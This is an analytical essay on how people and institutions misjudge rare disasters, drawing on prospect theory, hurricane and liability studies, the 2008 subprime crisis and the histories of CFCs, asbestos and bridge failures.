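Tversky and Kahneman (1992) had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure amounts of money. They used the choices to work out which sure amount each student considered equal to each gamble. For a 5 percent chance of losing $100, the median was a sure loss of $8. The gamble loses $5 on average, so a typical student would have overpaid for insurance against it.

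In prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman developed, people multiply the value of each outcome by a *decision weight* instead of its probability. For losses, they estimated the weight of a probability p as

w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

At p = 0.05, the top of the fraction is 0.127 and the bottom is 1.136, so a 5 percent chance counts as about 11 percent. The theory assumes that each extra dollar lost hurts slightly less than the one before, with the pain of losing x dollars proportional to x^0.88. A sure loss of c dollars therefore feels as bad as the gamble when c^0.88 = 0.111 × 100^0.88. This gives a loss of about $8.30, close to the students' $8.

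The students overweighted a rarer loss even more. They treated a 1 percent chance of losing $400 like a sure loss of $14, three and a half times the average loss of $4. But the formula fits best for probabilities between 5 and 95 percent, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. Financial crises and reactor meltdowns have yearly chances below 5 percent, so prospect theory does not establish how people will treat them.

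### When fear crowds out the odds

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term *probability neglect* for a tendency to think about how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all about how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein 2002) argues that strong emotions make this tendency worse. In an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, the median participant would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a $20 penalty and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance, so the odds clearly mattered. Electric shocks are more frightening than a $20 penalty, and *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser 2011) reports that people demanded the same price to accept a 1 percent chance of a painful but not dangerous shock as to accept a certain one.

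People also struggle to tell small probabilities apart even when they are calm. Sunstein cites a study by Kunreuther and colleagues in which people would pay about the same for insurance against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10 million. If that price is right for the 1 in 1 million risk, it is a tenth of what they should pay for the most likely risk and ten times what they should pay for the least likely.

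Probability neglect can cause too little caution as well as too much. In insurance experiments, people tended either to treat a small risk as zero or to pay far more than the expected loss. Sunstein's distinction between "off-screen" and "on-screen" risks resembles the threshold heuristic that Guttentag and Herring attribute to bankers. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90 percent said they would not wear a seat belt. Over 40,000 trips, that chance adds up to about 1 percent.

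Regulators have less excuse than individuals for ignoring small risks because they act for many people. One person can reasonably ignore a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will die. Sunstein thinks regulators can both neglect small risks and overreact to them, partly because the public demands action on whatever currently frightens it.

### What crash insurance costs

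In Kozlowski and colleagues' figures, option prices implied sizeable odds of a stock market crash even before 2008. Investors may have been overweighting a rare disaster, or they may have been paying a fair price for options that would pay out when they most needed the money.

Suppose an investor has a 3 percent chance each year of losing $100 in a crash. Insurance would pay out $3 a year on average. Someone with the same decision weights as Tversky and Kahneman's students would pay about $5.70 for it. A second investor judges the odds correctly but values a dollar twice as much after a crash. The payout is worth 0.03 × 2 × $100 = $6 to this investor, and each dollar of premium costs 0.97 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.03, so this investor would pay up to about $5.80. An economist who sees only the price can't tell whether the buyer overweights the chance of a crash or values money more after one.

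The sellers' profits aren't conclusive either, since any disaster insurance looks overpriced in a sample with too few disasters. Experimenters can avoid this problem by setting the true odds themselves. emlyon's *How perceptions of macroeconomic disaster frequency influence our financial decisions* describes such an experiment by Cornand, Corgnet and Gandré with 346 finance experts and 590 other people in France. The participants estimated how often economic disasters, meaning deep and lasting falls in GDP of more than 10 percent, had happened in 42 countries since 1870. The true figure was 3 percent a year, but the experts guessed 15 percent on average and the others 21.8 percent.

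Participants then divided money between a safe asset and a risky one that lost value in a disaster, and the researchers drew disasters at the historical rate. Those who overestimated the rate put too little into the risky asset. When the researchers told them the true rate, they lowered their estimates and invested more. The experiment took place in 2023 and 2024, soon after the Covid-19 pandemic, so the participants may have been unusually fearful. Wrong guesses also raise the average estimate, because a guess about a 3 percent rate can be far too high but at most 3 points too low. Still, professional knowledge did not prevent participants from overestimating the rate.

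### Managers near a hurricane

Company managers may also overweight disaster risk after a narrow escape, even though mistakes cost their firms money. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks*, compared US firms that were near a hurricane's disaster zone but escaped damage with firms farther away. The nearby firms increased their cash holdings by 1.1 percent of total assets more than the others, or about $15 million on average. Their cash holdings rose for a year and returned to their old level over the next. These firms were also more likely to mention hurricane risk in their regulatory filings, but that effect was gone after two years.

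Dessaint and Matray found that a hurricane didn't help predict another one nearby. Lecomte and Gahagan describe longer active and inactive periods in Florida, but if a hurricane signalled an active period, firms should have kept their extra cash for decades, and they didn't. Damage to the regional economy doesn't seem to explain the extra cash either. Firms exposed to hurricanes but far from the affected region also raised their cash holdings, as did US firms in earthquake zones after violent earthquakes abroad. A firm raised its cash holdings only the first two times a hurricane struck nearby.

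A hurricane reduced the market value of the firms it hit by $14 million on average, and the neighbouring firms had about a 6 percent chance of being hit by a major one. Their expected loss was about $0.8 million, far less than the $15 million they set aside. That comparison exaggerates the mistake, because the firms kept the cash and lost only what they could have earned by using it elsewhere. Shareholders put a lower value on each extra dollar of cash these firms held after the hurricane, which is better evidence of waste.

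If shareholders were wrong and the larger reserve was sensible, the managers' mistake was to hold too little cash before the hurricane and again two years later. Dessaint and Matray see their results as support for the idea that people neglect risks in long booms. They found the effect within the same firm under the same manager, so caution can fade even without newcomers replacing the people who remember the disaster. Gallagher's flood data had left that question open.

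Professional investors behave similarly. Alok, Kumar and colleagues found in *Do Fund Managers Misestimate Climatic Disaster Risk* (2020) that fund managers in a disaster region avoided the shares of firms in the disaster zone much more than distant managers did. The difference shrank with time and distance, and they did not attribute it to better local information. Avoiding these shares after hurricanes and tornadoes could cost the funds' investors money.

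### What caution has cost

In the late 1980s, widespread problems emerged with jaw implants made by Vitek, which filed for bankruptcy in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, a much richer company that had supplied one of the materials. In January 1993, DuPont told customers it would stop supplying materials for permanent implants within about a year, and other suppliers also withdrew. Liability law had not changed, but suppliers had become much more afraid of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation*, found that patenting of implants fell by 36 percent after 1990 relative to other medical devices, even excluding jaw and breast implants, the two kinds at the centre of the lawsuits.

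Galasso and Luo estimate the loss to patients, hospitals and manufacturers at $11.9 billion a year for hip and knee implants, pacemakers and catheters alone. The estimate falls to $4.1 billion if only 20 percent of hospitals would have considered using each new device. Neither estimate subtracts the cost of injuries that faulty new implants might have caused.

DuPont may have judged the danger correctly. It faced hundreds of lawsuits, and implant makers accounted for only a small share of sales at large suppliers like DuPont. A company that bears much of the risk but gets little of the benefit can be more cautious than is good for society even when it knows the odds, just as a bank that expects a rescue can be too reckless. In 1998, Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years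 later.

The implant case is not typical of liability. Two earlier studies found that greater liability risk increased research or patenting on average, partly because it rewarded safer designs. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) studied 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. Firms facing major lawsuits introduced about 40 percent fewer new products in the affected categories while the litigation lasted, typically about seven years. Their patenting did not fall, new product introductions soon recovered, and the devices introduced afterwards had fewer and less severe reported problems.

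Japan's response to the Fukushima accident may have caused deaths. The country shut down its nuclear reactors and replaced their output with fossil fuels, which made electricity more expensive. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) estimates that the higher prices led people to use less heating, which caused at least 1,280 extra deaths in 21 large cities between 2011 and 2014. By comparison, the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths.

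The shutdown was meant to prevent the next accident, so those deaths alone do not prove that it was a mistake. But at about 320 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every four years to save more lives than were lost. Even if massive tsunamis strike that coast every century, as Ramseyer says, accidents would happen much less often than every four years.

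Caution can also delay the discovery of harm. Gans (2024) points out in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that if some harms appear only when people use a technology, a regulator who delays its use will learn about them later.

### How often regulators raise false alarms

If overreaction were common in regulation, there should be many rules against dangers that turned out not to exist. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They accepted only four:

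- In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
- In 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came.
- In 1977, US regulators required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin because they believed it caused cancer in humans.
- The US Food and Drug Administration was reluctant to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

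In about a third of the 88 cases, Hansen and Tickner found evidence of a real danger. In another third, scientists had not settled the question. Most of the rest were scares that led to no regulation, dangers that critics had defined too narrowly, or cases in which reducing one risk increased another. Hansen and Tickner conclude that regulators miss real dangers far more often than they act on false ones. They also say that when the editors of an earlier volume asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution, no suitable ones emerged, although industry had a strong incentive to supply them.

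But Hansen and Tickner's definition makes false alarms hard to find. A case counts only if a government acted and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the suspected danger was absent. Absence is difficult to prove, and they note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had listed only one substance as probably not causing cancer in humans. If all the unsettled cases turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from four to more than 30.

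The definition also leaves out some of the harm that concerns critics of precaution. Hansen and Tickner do not count the fear that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine caused autism, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, even though vaccination rates in the United Kingdom fell. They also exclude the long halt in US nuclear plant construction after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, which critics such as Graham blame for the country's dependence on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner have a good argument for excluding the halt. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident, utilities had already deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished nuclear plants and cancelled nine, largely because of rising costs and slower growth in demand.

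The count also does not show how often regulators overreact in general, because the 88 cases came mostly from a few critical books and articles, not from a random sample of regulations. Researchers did not choose the known cases of missed dangers at random either.

Acting on a false alarm can also be reasonable. The swine flu virus had infected 12 soldiers, killing one, and resembled the strain behind the 1918 pandemic. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, while the 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion and about 33,000 lives. If vaccination could have prevented half the financial cost of a similar pandemic, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above about 7 percent. But the vaccinations led to some deaths, and officials rejected a cheaper compromise of stockpiling the vaccine until the danger became clearer.

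### What the two views still disagree about

Much of the evidence fits both views once we consider when people made their decisions. The managers near hurricanes raised their cash holdings just after the disaster and reduced them within two years. Gallagher's homeowners bought and dropped flood insurance in a similar pattern, but more slowly. A study of only the months after a disaster will therefore find more caution than a study of the tenth quiet year.

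The description–experience gap suggests that people can be too cautious about a rare disaster after a vivid warning, and not cautious enough after years of uneventful work. But this is only a tendency, since participants in the French experiment became less cautious when the researchers told them the odds. Investors can also overweight only the dangers someone has thought of, such as a meltdown or a crash.

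The remaining disagreement is about the right level of caution. Depending on which cash reserve was correct, the managers held either too much cash after the hurricane or too little the rest of the time. Long records make it possible to estimate the chance of a hurricane and judge which mistake they made. The odds are much less certain for financial crises and new technologies, so a sudden rise in caution after a disaster could be an overreaction or a brief correction of long neglect.

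## What the 2008 crisis says about the rival explanations

Before 2008, nobody had a long record of nationwide US house price crashes from which to judge how cautious to be. But there is good evidence of what people believed before the crisis, because analysts wrote down their forecasts and insiders bought and sold their own homes.

House prices in 20 large US metropolitan areas doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent by 2011. During the boom, lenders made many *subprime* mortgages, mainly to people with poor credit histories, and banks turned pools of these loans into bonds. Investors who bought the bonds could have underestimated either how many borrowers would default if house prices fell or how likely prices were to fall. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues, in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, separate these two mistakes with the formula df/dt = df/dp × dp/dt,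 where f is foreclosures, p is house prices and t is time. They found that analysts at the big banks had a good idea of df/dp, the effect of prices on foreclosures, but were wrong about dp/dt, the path of prices.

### What Lehman's analysts expected

In August 2005, analysts at the investment bank Lehman Brothers estimated the losses on a pool of new subprime loans in five scenarios. Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012) reproduce the figures in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*

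| Scenario | Yearly change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| Unnamed | +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Base | Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| Pessimistic | 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

These probabilities give an average loss of 6.0 percent. By February 2012, forecasters expected similar deals to lose about 22 percent. In the meltdown scenario, house prices fell by a total of about 14 percent, less than half the actual fall in the 20 metropolitan areas, so its loss estimate was fairly accurate for a fall of that size.

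These analysts had therefore considered the risk of a falling market, but prices fell further than in any of their scenarios.

It is hard to say whether Lehman's analysts were unreasonable to put the chance of a large national fall in house prices at 5 percent. The last such fall had been in the 1930s. By the rule of three, 70 years without one are compatible with a yearly chance of up to 4.3 percent, or about 12 percent over three years. The analysts' optimistic scenarios are harder to defend. They gave a 30 percent chance to prices rising by at least 8 percent a year, but the economist Robert Shiller had calculated that house prices rose less than 1 percent a year faster than inflation between 1890 and 2004.

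A mistake about these odds hurt some investors much more than others. Banks divide a pool into layers called *tranches*, and the lowest-rated tranche takes the first losses. Suppose a meltdown really had a 30 percent chance of happening and the base scenario only 25 percent. The average loss on the whole pool would rise from 6.0 to 8.9 percent, but a tranche that lost money only in a meltdown would be six times as likely to lose money.

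Analysts were also slow to change their minds. JPMorgan titled a report on house price appreciation (HPA) "Continued stabilization in HPA" in March 2007 and another "Near bottom on HPA" in September. The November title began with "UGLY!" This fits Gennaioli and colleagues' later model, in which good news leads people to ignore the first signs of trouble.

### How much the data could have told them

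The 2008 crisis gives some support to the view that short records mislead careful learners. Almost no subprime loans existed before 1998, and the banks' data included no sustained fall in house prices. In June 2005, an analyst at one bank explained that the bank did not project losses for price falls steeper than 2.5 percent because its data "contained no meaningful home price declines". But by December, analysts at the same bank had estimated the losses if prices fell by 30 percent on the coasts and 10 percent inland. They could therefore estimate the losses despite the gap in the data, though with less certainty.

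The data also made the loans look safer than they were. *Financial Bubbles, Real Estate bubbles, Derivative Bubbles* (2009) cites research by Demyanyk and Van Hemert, who found that subprime loans had been very risky since 2001, but that rising house prices hid the danger by letting borrowers refinance. The banks mostly used databases of loans, which would show three repaid loans and one default for a borrower who refinanced three times and then lost the house. A database of homeowners would show one foreclosure.

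Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues tested what a careful analyst could have learned from records of Massachusetts homeowners by the end of 2004. They fitted one model to data from 2000 to 2004, when house prices only rose, and another to data from 1990 to 2004, which included a period when they fell. They gave both models the actual house prices through 2007 and compared the predicted foreclosures with the real ones.

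| Data used to fit the model | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 subprime buyers | Share predicted, 2005 subprime buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–04 | About 85% | 63% |
| 1990–2004 | Just over half | One-third |

The longer record gave worse predictions even though it included a fall in prices. Few people had bought homes with subprime loans in the 1990s, and the model fitted to the longer record underestimated how much more often such buyers would default. The shorter record worked better because it contained more of these buyers. The researchers could still use it to estimate the effect of falling prices because their model assumed a curved relationship between foreclosures and the owner's *equity* (the value of the home minus the debt), which they could extend to owners who owed more than their homes were worth.

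A careful analyst could therefore have predicted much of the damage from a fall in house prices without having seen one. Predicting the fall itself was a separate problem, which the hedge fund manager John Paulson solved with public data, although he had never traded mortgages before. After inflation, prices had risen 1.4 percent a year between 1975 and 2000, then more than 7 percent a year for five years. Paulson's firm concluded that they would have to drop by almost 40 percent to return to their trend, bought insurance against defaults on subprime securities, and made $15 billion.

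Paulson's success shows that the information was available, but not that every careful investor would have reached the same conclusion. Investors who made the same bet too early paid for the insurance while prices kept rising, and we hear much less about them.

### Two ways to rate securities backed by the same loans

The best test of the rival explanations comes from two kinds of security that depended on the same subprime loans. A typical subprime bond deal contained about 2,000 loans. Its lower tranches could often absorb losses of more than 20 percent of the money lent. So if lenders recovered half of each loan after foreclosure, 40 percent of borrowers could lose their homes before investors in the top-rated (AAA) tranche lost any money.

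Banks then pooled 90 to 100 lower-rated tranches, mostly rated BBB, from many such deals. They divided this pool into tranches as well and called the result a *collateralized debt obligation*, or CDO. The top tranche was safe only if most of the BBB tranches in the pool did not fail together.

Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5 percent chance of failing, and its top tranche loses money if more than 20 of them fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 50 million. If the tranches only fail all at once, because of a national fall in house prices, the chance is 1 in 20.

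Analysts used different methods to rate the two kinds of security. For mortgage bonds, they modelled the individual loans, using data such as the borrower's credit score and equity. They could then assume a fall in house prices, calculate how many owners would owe more than their homes were worth, and estimate how many would default. Given such a fall, the models predicted that borrowers across the country would default together, although nothing like that had happened in recent history.

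CDO analysts used past market data, including the price of insurance against default, to estimate how often BBB tranches would fail together. They did not model the underlying loans. House prices had not fallen nationally in the period the data covered, so the correlations were low, and the analysts assumed they would stay low. Foote and colleagues suggest that this habit came from earlier CDOs made of corporate bonds, for which past correlations had been a good guide.

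Investors lost money on fewer than 10 percent of the AAA mortgage bonds issued in 2006, but on about 90 percent of the AAA tranches of that year's CDOs. Rating agencies downgraded many of the mortgage bonds, so an investor who had to sell early could still lose money. The CDOs also held riskier assets, though their ratings should have accounted for that.

Neither the way agencies were paid nor the lack of a crash in the data can easily explain why only the CDO ratings failed so badly. Issuers paid the agencies to rate both kinds of security, and both groups of analysts had data without a crash. The difference was that the bond analysts asked what would cause borrowers to default, while the CDO analysts asked how often tranches had failed together before. The CDO analysts' method had no way to include a national fall in house prices, so for them it was a neglected risk in the full sense. As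 in the over-issuance model, banks sold far more "safe" claims than the underlying loans could support.

Analysts who saw the danger sometimes worked for the same bank as the people buying the risky securities. In 2005, mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out the BBB tranches of subprime deals. UBS was meanwhile issuing CDOs made of such tranches and investing heavily in them. By June 2008 it had lost $38.2 billion on mortgages. Foote and colleagues, who generally reject explanations based on incentives, concede that employees who saw the danger may have had no reason to speak up or may have been ignored.

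### What insiders did with their own money

Bankers seem not to have known that these securities were bad. If they had, we would expect them to have sold them, but Wall Street's securities firms held about $130 billion of mortgage CDOs just before the crisis. Six of the ten institutions with the largest subprime losses by June 2008 owned companies that made subprime loans. Executives at Bear Stearns, another bank with a large subprime business, had invested their own money in two of its hedge funds that collapsed in 2007.

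Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, inferred what securitisation managers believed from how they bought and sold their own homes, where they would bear the losses from a mistake themselves. A bank's losses do not show what its managers believed, because other people bear most of the losses and the bank may have kept some securities to reassure buyers. The researchers chose 400 mid-level managers from the 2006 registration list of the securitisation industry's largest conference and traced their property dealings in public records. They did the same for 400 stock analysts who did not cover homebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not specialise in property, as comparison groups.

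If the managers had expected a crash, they should have sold homes in 2004–06 or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither. In 2005, managers who owned homes bought a second home or moved to a more expensive one at a rate of 121 per 1,000, compared with 70 per 1,000 for the stock analysts and 82 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, only the gap with the analysts was statistically significant. That gap was larger in Southern California, where the boom was stronger, than in New York.

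Cheng and colleagues also compared each person's returns from 2000 to 2010 with what they would have earned by keeping the homes they owned at the start. On this measure, the managers did 2.7 percentage points worse than the stock analysts. Managers on the side of the business that sold mortgage securities did 6 points worse than those on the side that bought them, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known the crash was coming.

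Rising pay could explain some of the purchases. Among managers who bought homes, the average income on mortgage applications rose from about $246,000 in 2000–03 to $339,000 in 2004–06. But managers were quicker than the other groups to sell homes they bought during the boom in 2007–09, which suggests that they wrongly expected their high incomes to last. The records do not show whether any managers bet against housing in other ways, and they do not cover top executives. Because the managers were not subprime borrowers, the records also do not show what they thought of subprime loans.

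### The reply from those who stress pay and rescue

People who blame incentives can accept that the managers were optimistic about house prices. Cheng and colleagues cite many studies finding that lenders checked subprime borrowers less carefully when they could sell the loans. A lender can sincerely expect house prices to rise and still sell loans that nobody has checked properly. But sellers labelled loans made without proof of income, so investors knew about some of the poor checking. They bought these loans anyway because they expected rising prices to cover any losses.

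Pay may also have helped create the optimism. *The 2007-2008 financial crisis* (Cornand and Gimet, 2011) lists conditions that Herring thought encouraged disaster myopia before the crisis, including fees that banks counted as income immediately, bonuses tied to current revenue and frequent job changes among risk-takers. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot show whether bad incentives caused the managers' mistaken beliefs. It also cannot show whether banks borrowed cheaply for these investments because lenders expected a rescue.

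The two explanations lead to different remedies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to keep part of the risk on many of the mortgages they sell. That should help if lenders knew the loans were bad, but it would help less if they expected house prices to keep rising, because they would have been happy to keep a share.

### What economists and officials believed

Many people who earned nothing from mortgage sales were also optimistic. Gerardi, Foote and Willen, in *Reasonable People Did Disagree*, found that many economists tried to justify high house prices before the crash, and that even the more sceptical ones would not say definitely that there was a bubble. The few who did call it a bubble often did so years before the peak and lost credibility. The paper concludes that the optimistic forecasts of 2005 were wrong but not unreasonable at the time. Gerardi and Willen, both economists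 at regional Federal Reserve banks, also worked on the studies of the Lehman forecasts and the Massachusetts homeowners, so the three studies are not independent evidence.

The evidence on officials is thinner. In July 2002, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a Senate committee that house prices were rising because of low mortgage rates, immigration and a shortage of land in some areas. *2000-2003 Real Estate Bubble in the UK but not in the USA* cites this testimony and supports it with a mathematical method for detecting bubbles. But Greenspan spoke four years before the peak, and a central banker who feared a crash might not have said so in public.

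Economists inside the Federal Reserve disagreed about house prices. In 2004, Jonathan McCarthy and Richard Peach of the New York Fed argued that prices were reasonable, while Joshua Gallin of the Board of Governors was among the pessimists. A short record or disaster myopia could explain some officials' optimism, but banking bonuses cannot.

*WARNING* (2010), a paper on the limits of mathematical models in finance, favours disaster myopia as the explanation for how senior managers at financial firms behaved. It argues that between 1998 and 2006 these managers did not worry about a national fall in house prices because the last one was too long ago and markets had changed so much since. That is plausible, but the managers could also have concluded from studying the available data that they did not need to worry.

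### A test on thousands of banks

Cornand and Gimet looked for disaster myopia in the balance sheets of 7,360 banks in 151 countries from 2002 to 2009. If the theory is right, banks should take more risk as the last crisis recedes and less after a new one. They found that a bank's risk-taking in one year strongly predicted its risk-taking in the next. Risk-taking rose from the middle of the decade until 2007, then fell in 2008 and 2009. They conclude that the crisis shows evidence of disaster myopia.

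The results do not fully support that conclusion. Banks change their balance sheets slowly, so their risk-taking would probably persist whatever their managers believed. The data also cover only one boom and crash, and a bank whose managers knew the danger but expected a rescue could have shown the same rise and fall.

Cornand and Gimet also use an odd measure of risk, a bank's liquid assets, such as cash, divided by its liabilities other than short-term funding. This ratio rises when a bank relies more on short-term funding, which is risky, but also when it holds more cash, which makes it safer. If two banks had the same liabilities, the one with $150 million of liquid assets would count as three times as risky as the one with $50 million.

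Two further results offer weak evidence about the rival explanations. In one version of the test, banks in industrialised countries took more risk than banks elsewhere, perhaps because emerging countries had learned from more recent crises. In several versions, smaller banks took more risk, which does not fit the idea that big banks gambled because they expected a rescue. But Cornand and Gimet measured size by net income, so these banks may have been less profitable rather than smaller.

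### How the four views compare

If investors had overweighted the chance of a housing crash, insurance against one should have been expensive. Yet the cost of insuring BBB-rated subprime bonds stayed flat during 2006, although house prices were falling by the third quarter, and started to rise only in early 2007. Paulson made so much money because other investors had sold the insurance too cheaply. Share option prices had implied sizeable odds of a stock market crash for years, so investors seem to have feared the kind of crash they remembered and given little weight to a housing crash, which they had no memory of.

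| View | What it predicts | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|
| People neglect what they have not recently seen | Analysts ignore a national fall in house prices or think it very unlikely, and insiders risk their own money | Lehman's analysts gave a fall a 5% chance, CDO analysts left it out, and securitisation managers bought more homes. The bank test adds little. |
| Short records mislead even careful learners | Analysts with the same gap in their data make the same mistake | This fits the house price forecasts, which divided economists too. It does not fit the ratings, since bond analysts handled the gap much better than CDO analysts. |
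| Decision-makers know the risk but do not bear its cost | Insiders protect their own money and sell bad securities to others | Banks kept many of the worst securities and managers did badly on their own homes. Careless lending and the failure to act on warnings inside UBS fit better. |
| People overweight rare dangers | Insurance against a housing crash is expensive | Insurance on subprime bonds stayed cheap throughout 2006. |

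## What technologies with late-discovered harms show

During the housing boom, analysts left out a danger or judged it very unlikely because past data showed little sign of it, and banks then relied far too heavily on their estimates. Technologies with late-discovered harms only partly fit this pattern. Of five well-known cases, only CFC damage to the ozone layer began as a complete surprise. In the other four, someone had evidence of danger before the worst damage occurred, and the people in charge went ahead anyway.

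Two of the five come from *Late lessons from early warnings* (Harremoës, Gee and colleagues, 2001), a European Environment Agency volume of 14 histories of hazards. The histories describe when the first credible warning came, what governments did about it and the consequences of the delay.

### Forty years of CFCs without a warning

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) went on sale as refrigerants around 1930. They did not catch fire or poison people, unlike the ammonia and sulphur dioxide they replaced. Manufacturers later used them in spray cans, air conditioners, foam and industrial cleaning. According to NOAA's *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, releases of the two most widely used CFCs grew from insignificant amounts in the 1950s to more than 700,000 tonnes a year in the early 1970s.

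In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained where CFCs ended up. The stability that made the gases safe in a kitchen also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a loose oxygen atom and can then react again, so one chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts.

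Forty years of safe refrigerators gave no evidence about whether the CFCs in them harmed the ozone layer, because nobody had connected the two. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* says that before 1974 people did not realize an ozone hole was even possible. CFCs are therefore the clearest example of an unforeseen harm, and they support the view that even a careful learner would have been surprised.

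The agency also argues that regulators could have been warier from the start. They knew that CFCs were artificial, lasted a long time and would spread everywhere, so any problem would take many years to go away. These properties were good reason to think that any unexpected harm would be serious, but much less reason to expect harm, since plenty of long-lasting substances do none.

The response was far slower than in a securities market, where prices can collapse in weeks. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1977, several years before most of Europe. In 1985, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a large springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which they had found during research with another purpose. In 1987, governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs. Thirteen years of CFC releases at the early-1970s rate would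 total about 9 million tonnes. If a gas stays in the atmosphere for 100 years on average, 61 percent of each year's release is still there 50 years later.

Rich countries had stopped making most CFCs by 1996. They have also paid more than $3 billion into a fund that helps poorer countries switch to alternatives, though that is only part of the total cost. CHE (2013), a US environmental health group, cites a United Nations estimate that action from 1987 avoided 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cases of cataracts.

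### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos mining began in Canada in 1879. The mineral does not burn, and manufacturers put it in insulation, pipes, boilers and brakes. Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* traces what people knew about its dangers and how they responded.

| Year | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reports lung injuries among asbestos workers | None |
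| 1906 | A French inspector reports about 50 deaths among female asbestos textile workers. A London doctor describes a patient who said his nine workmates had all died. | A British inquiry leaves asbestos off its list of industrial diseases |
| 1918 | Insurers see enough disease to assume the work is harmful | US and Canadian insurers refuse to cover asbestos workers |
| 1930 | A British survey finds asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those employed for 20 years or more | Britain introduces dust rules in 1931 but brings only two prosecutions by 1968 |
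| 1955 | Long-serving workers have ten times the expected rate of lung cancer | Britain begins compensating for it some 30 years later, and only alongside asbestosis |
| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa find asbestos exposure in 45 of 47 cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer | Britain and the European Union adopt full bans in 1998–99 |

The European Union imported more than 800,000 tonnes of asbestos a year until 1980, two decades after the mesothelioma findings, so missing data cannot explain its continued use. When Gee and Greenberg wrote in 2001, researchers expected asbestos to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the next 35 years. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch study estimated that a ban in 1965, when most experts already accepted the link with mesothelioma, would have spared 34,000 of the country's 52,600 expected victims and saved 41 billion of the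 67 billion guilders in expected costs.

People who wanted reassurance could find it in the data, because asbestos diseases took so long to appear. Lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathed the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. Suppose a factory halves its dust every 20 years and a disease takes 30 years to appear. The newest cases then come from air almost three times as dusty as today's, so managers can always blame conditions that no longer exist. They may be right, but nobody will know for another 30 years. Gee and Greenberg call this problem the "latency lacuna". The London doctor had already told the 1906 inquiry that factories were taking more trouble to control dust.

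Workers also pointed to the healthy pensioners who came to the company's annual party. The sick and the dead did not come, so the guests were a misleading sample. Deane had described this mistake in 1898 and asked for comparative death rates instead, but no one collected them systematically for decades.

Asbestos fits the incentive explanation better. Turner Brothers, a leading British manufacturer, was paying some widows of workers with asbestosis £1 a week when its profits peaked at almost £9 million a year in 1965. Workers, their families, the health service and building owners bore most of the cost. Insurers, who would have had to pay claims, were among the first to act. Their successors forgot the lesson, a lapse that looks more like disaster myopia. US pollution claims, many of them for asbestos, brought Lloyd's of London close to collapse in the early 1990s.

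Asbestos also had benefits. Works in Progress' *The asbestos times* argues that it was central to controlling urban fires, which killed thousands of people a year as cities grew. Banning it in 1898 might have led to more deaths from fire. This is a weaker defence of using it in the 1970s, when substitutes existed for most purposes. It also does not excuse the failure to control dust in factories, since dust control would have kept the benefits.

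### Bridges that outgrew their evidence

Asbestos makers ignored harm their product was already causing. Bridge designers, by contrast, had a good record, but it came from bridges unlike the ones they were about to build.

In 1977, the engineers Sibly and Walker published a study of 143 structural accidents. Brady's *The 30 year failure cycle* describes the bridge failures in which they saw a common pattern: the Dee in 1847, the Tay in 1879, Quebec in 1907, Tacoma Narrows in 1940 and a group of box girder bridges around 1970. Each time, engineers followed the accepted design method, but an effect that hardly mattered in early bridges of that type became decisive as the bridges grew longer or lighter. Sibly and Walker concluded that a designer, "perhaps a little complacent, simply extended the design method once too often".

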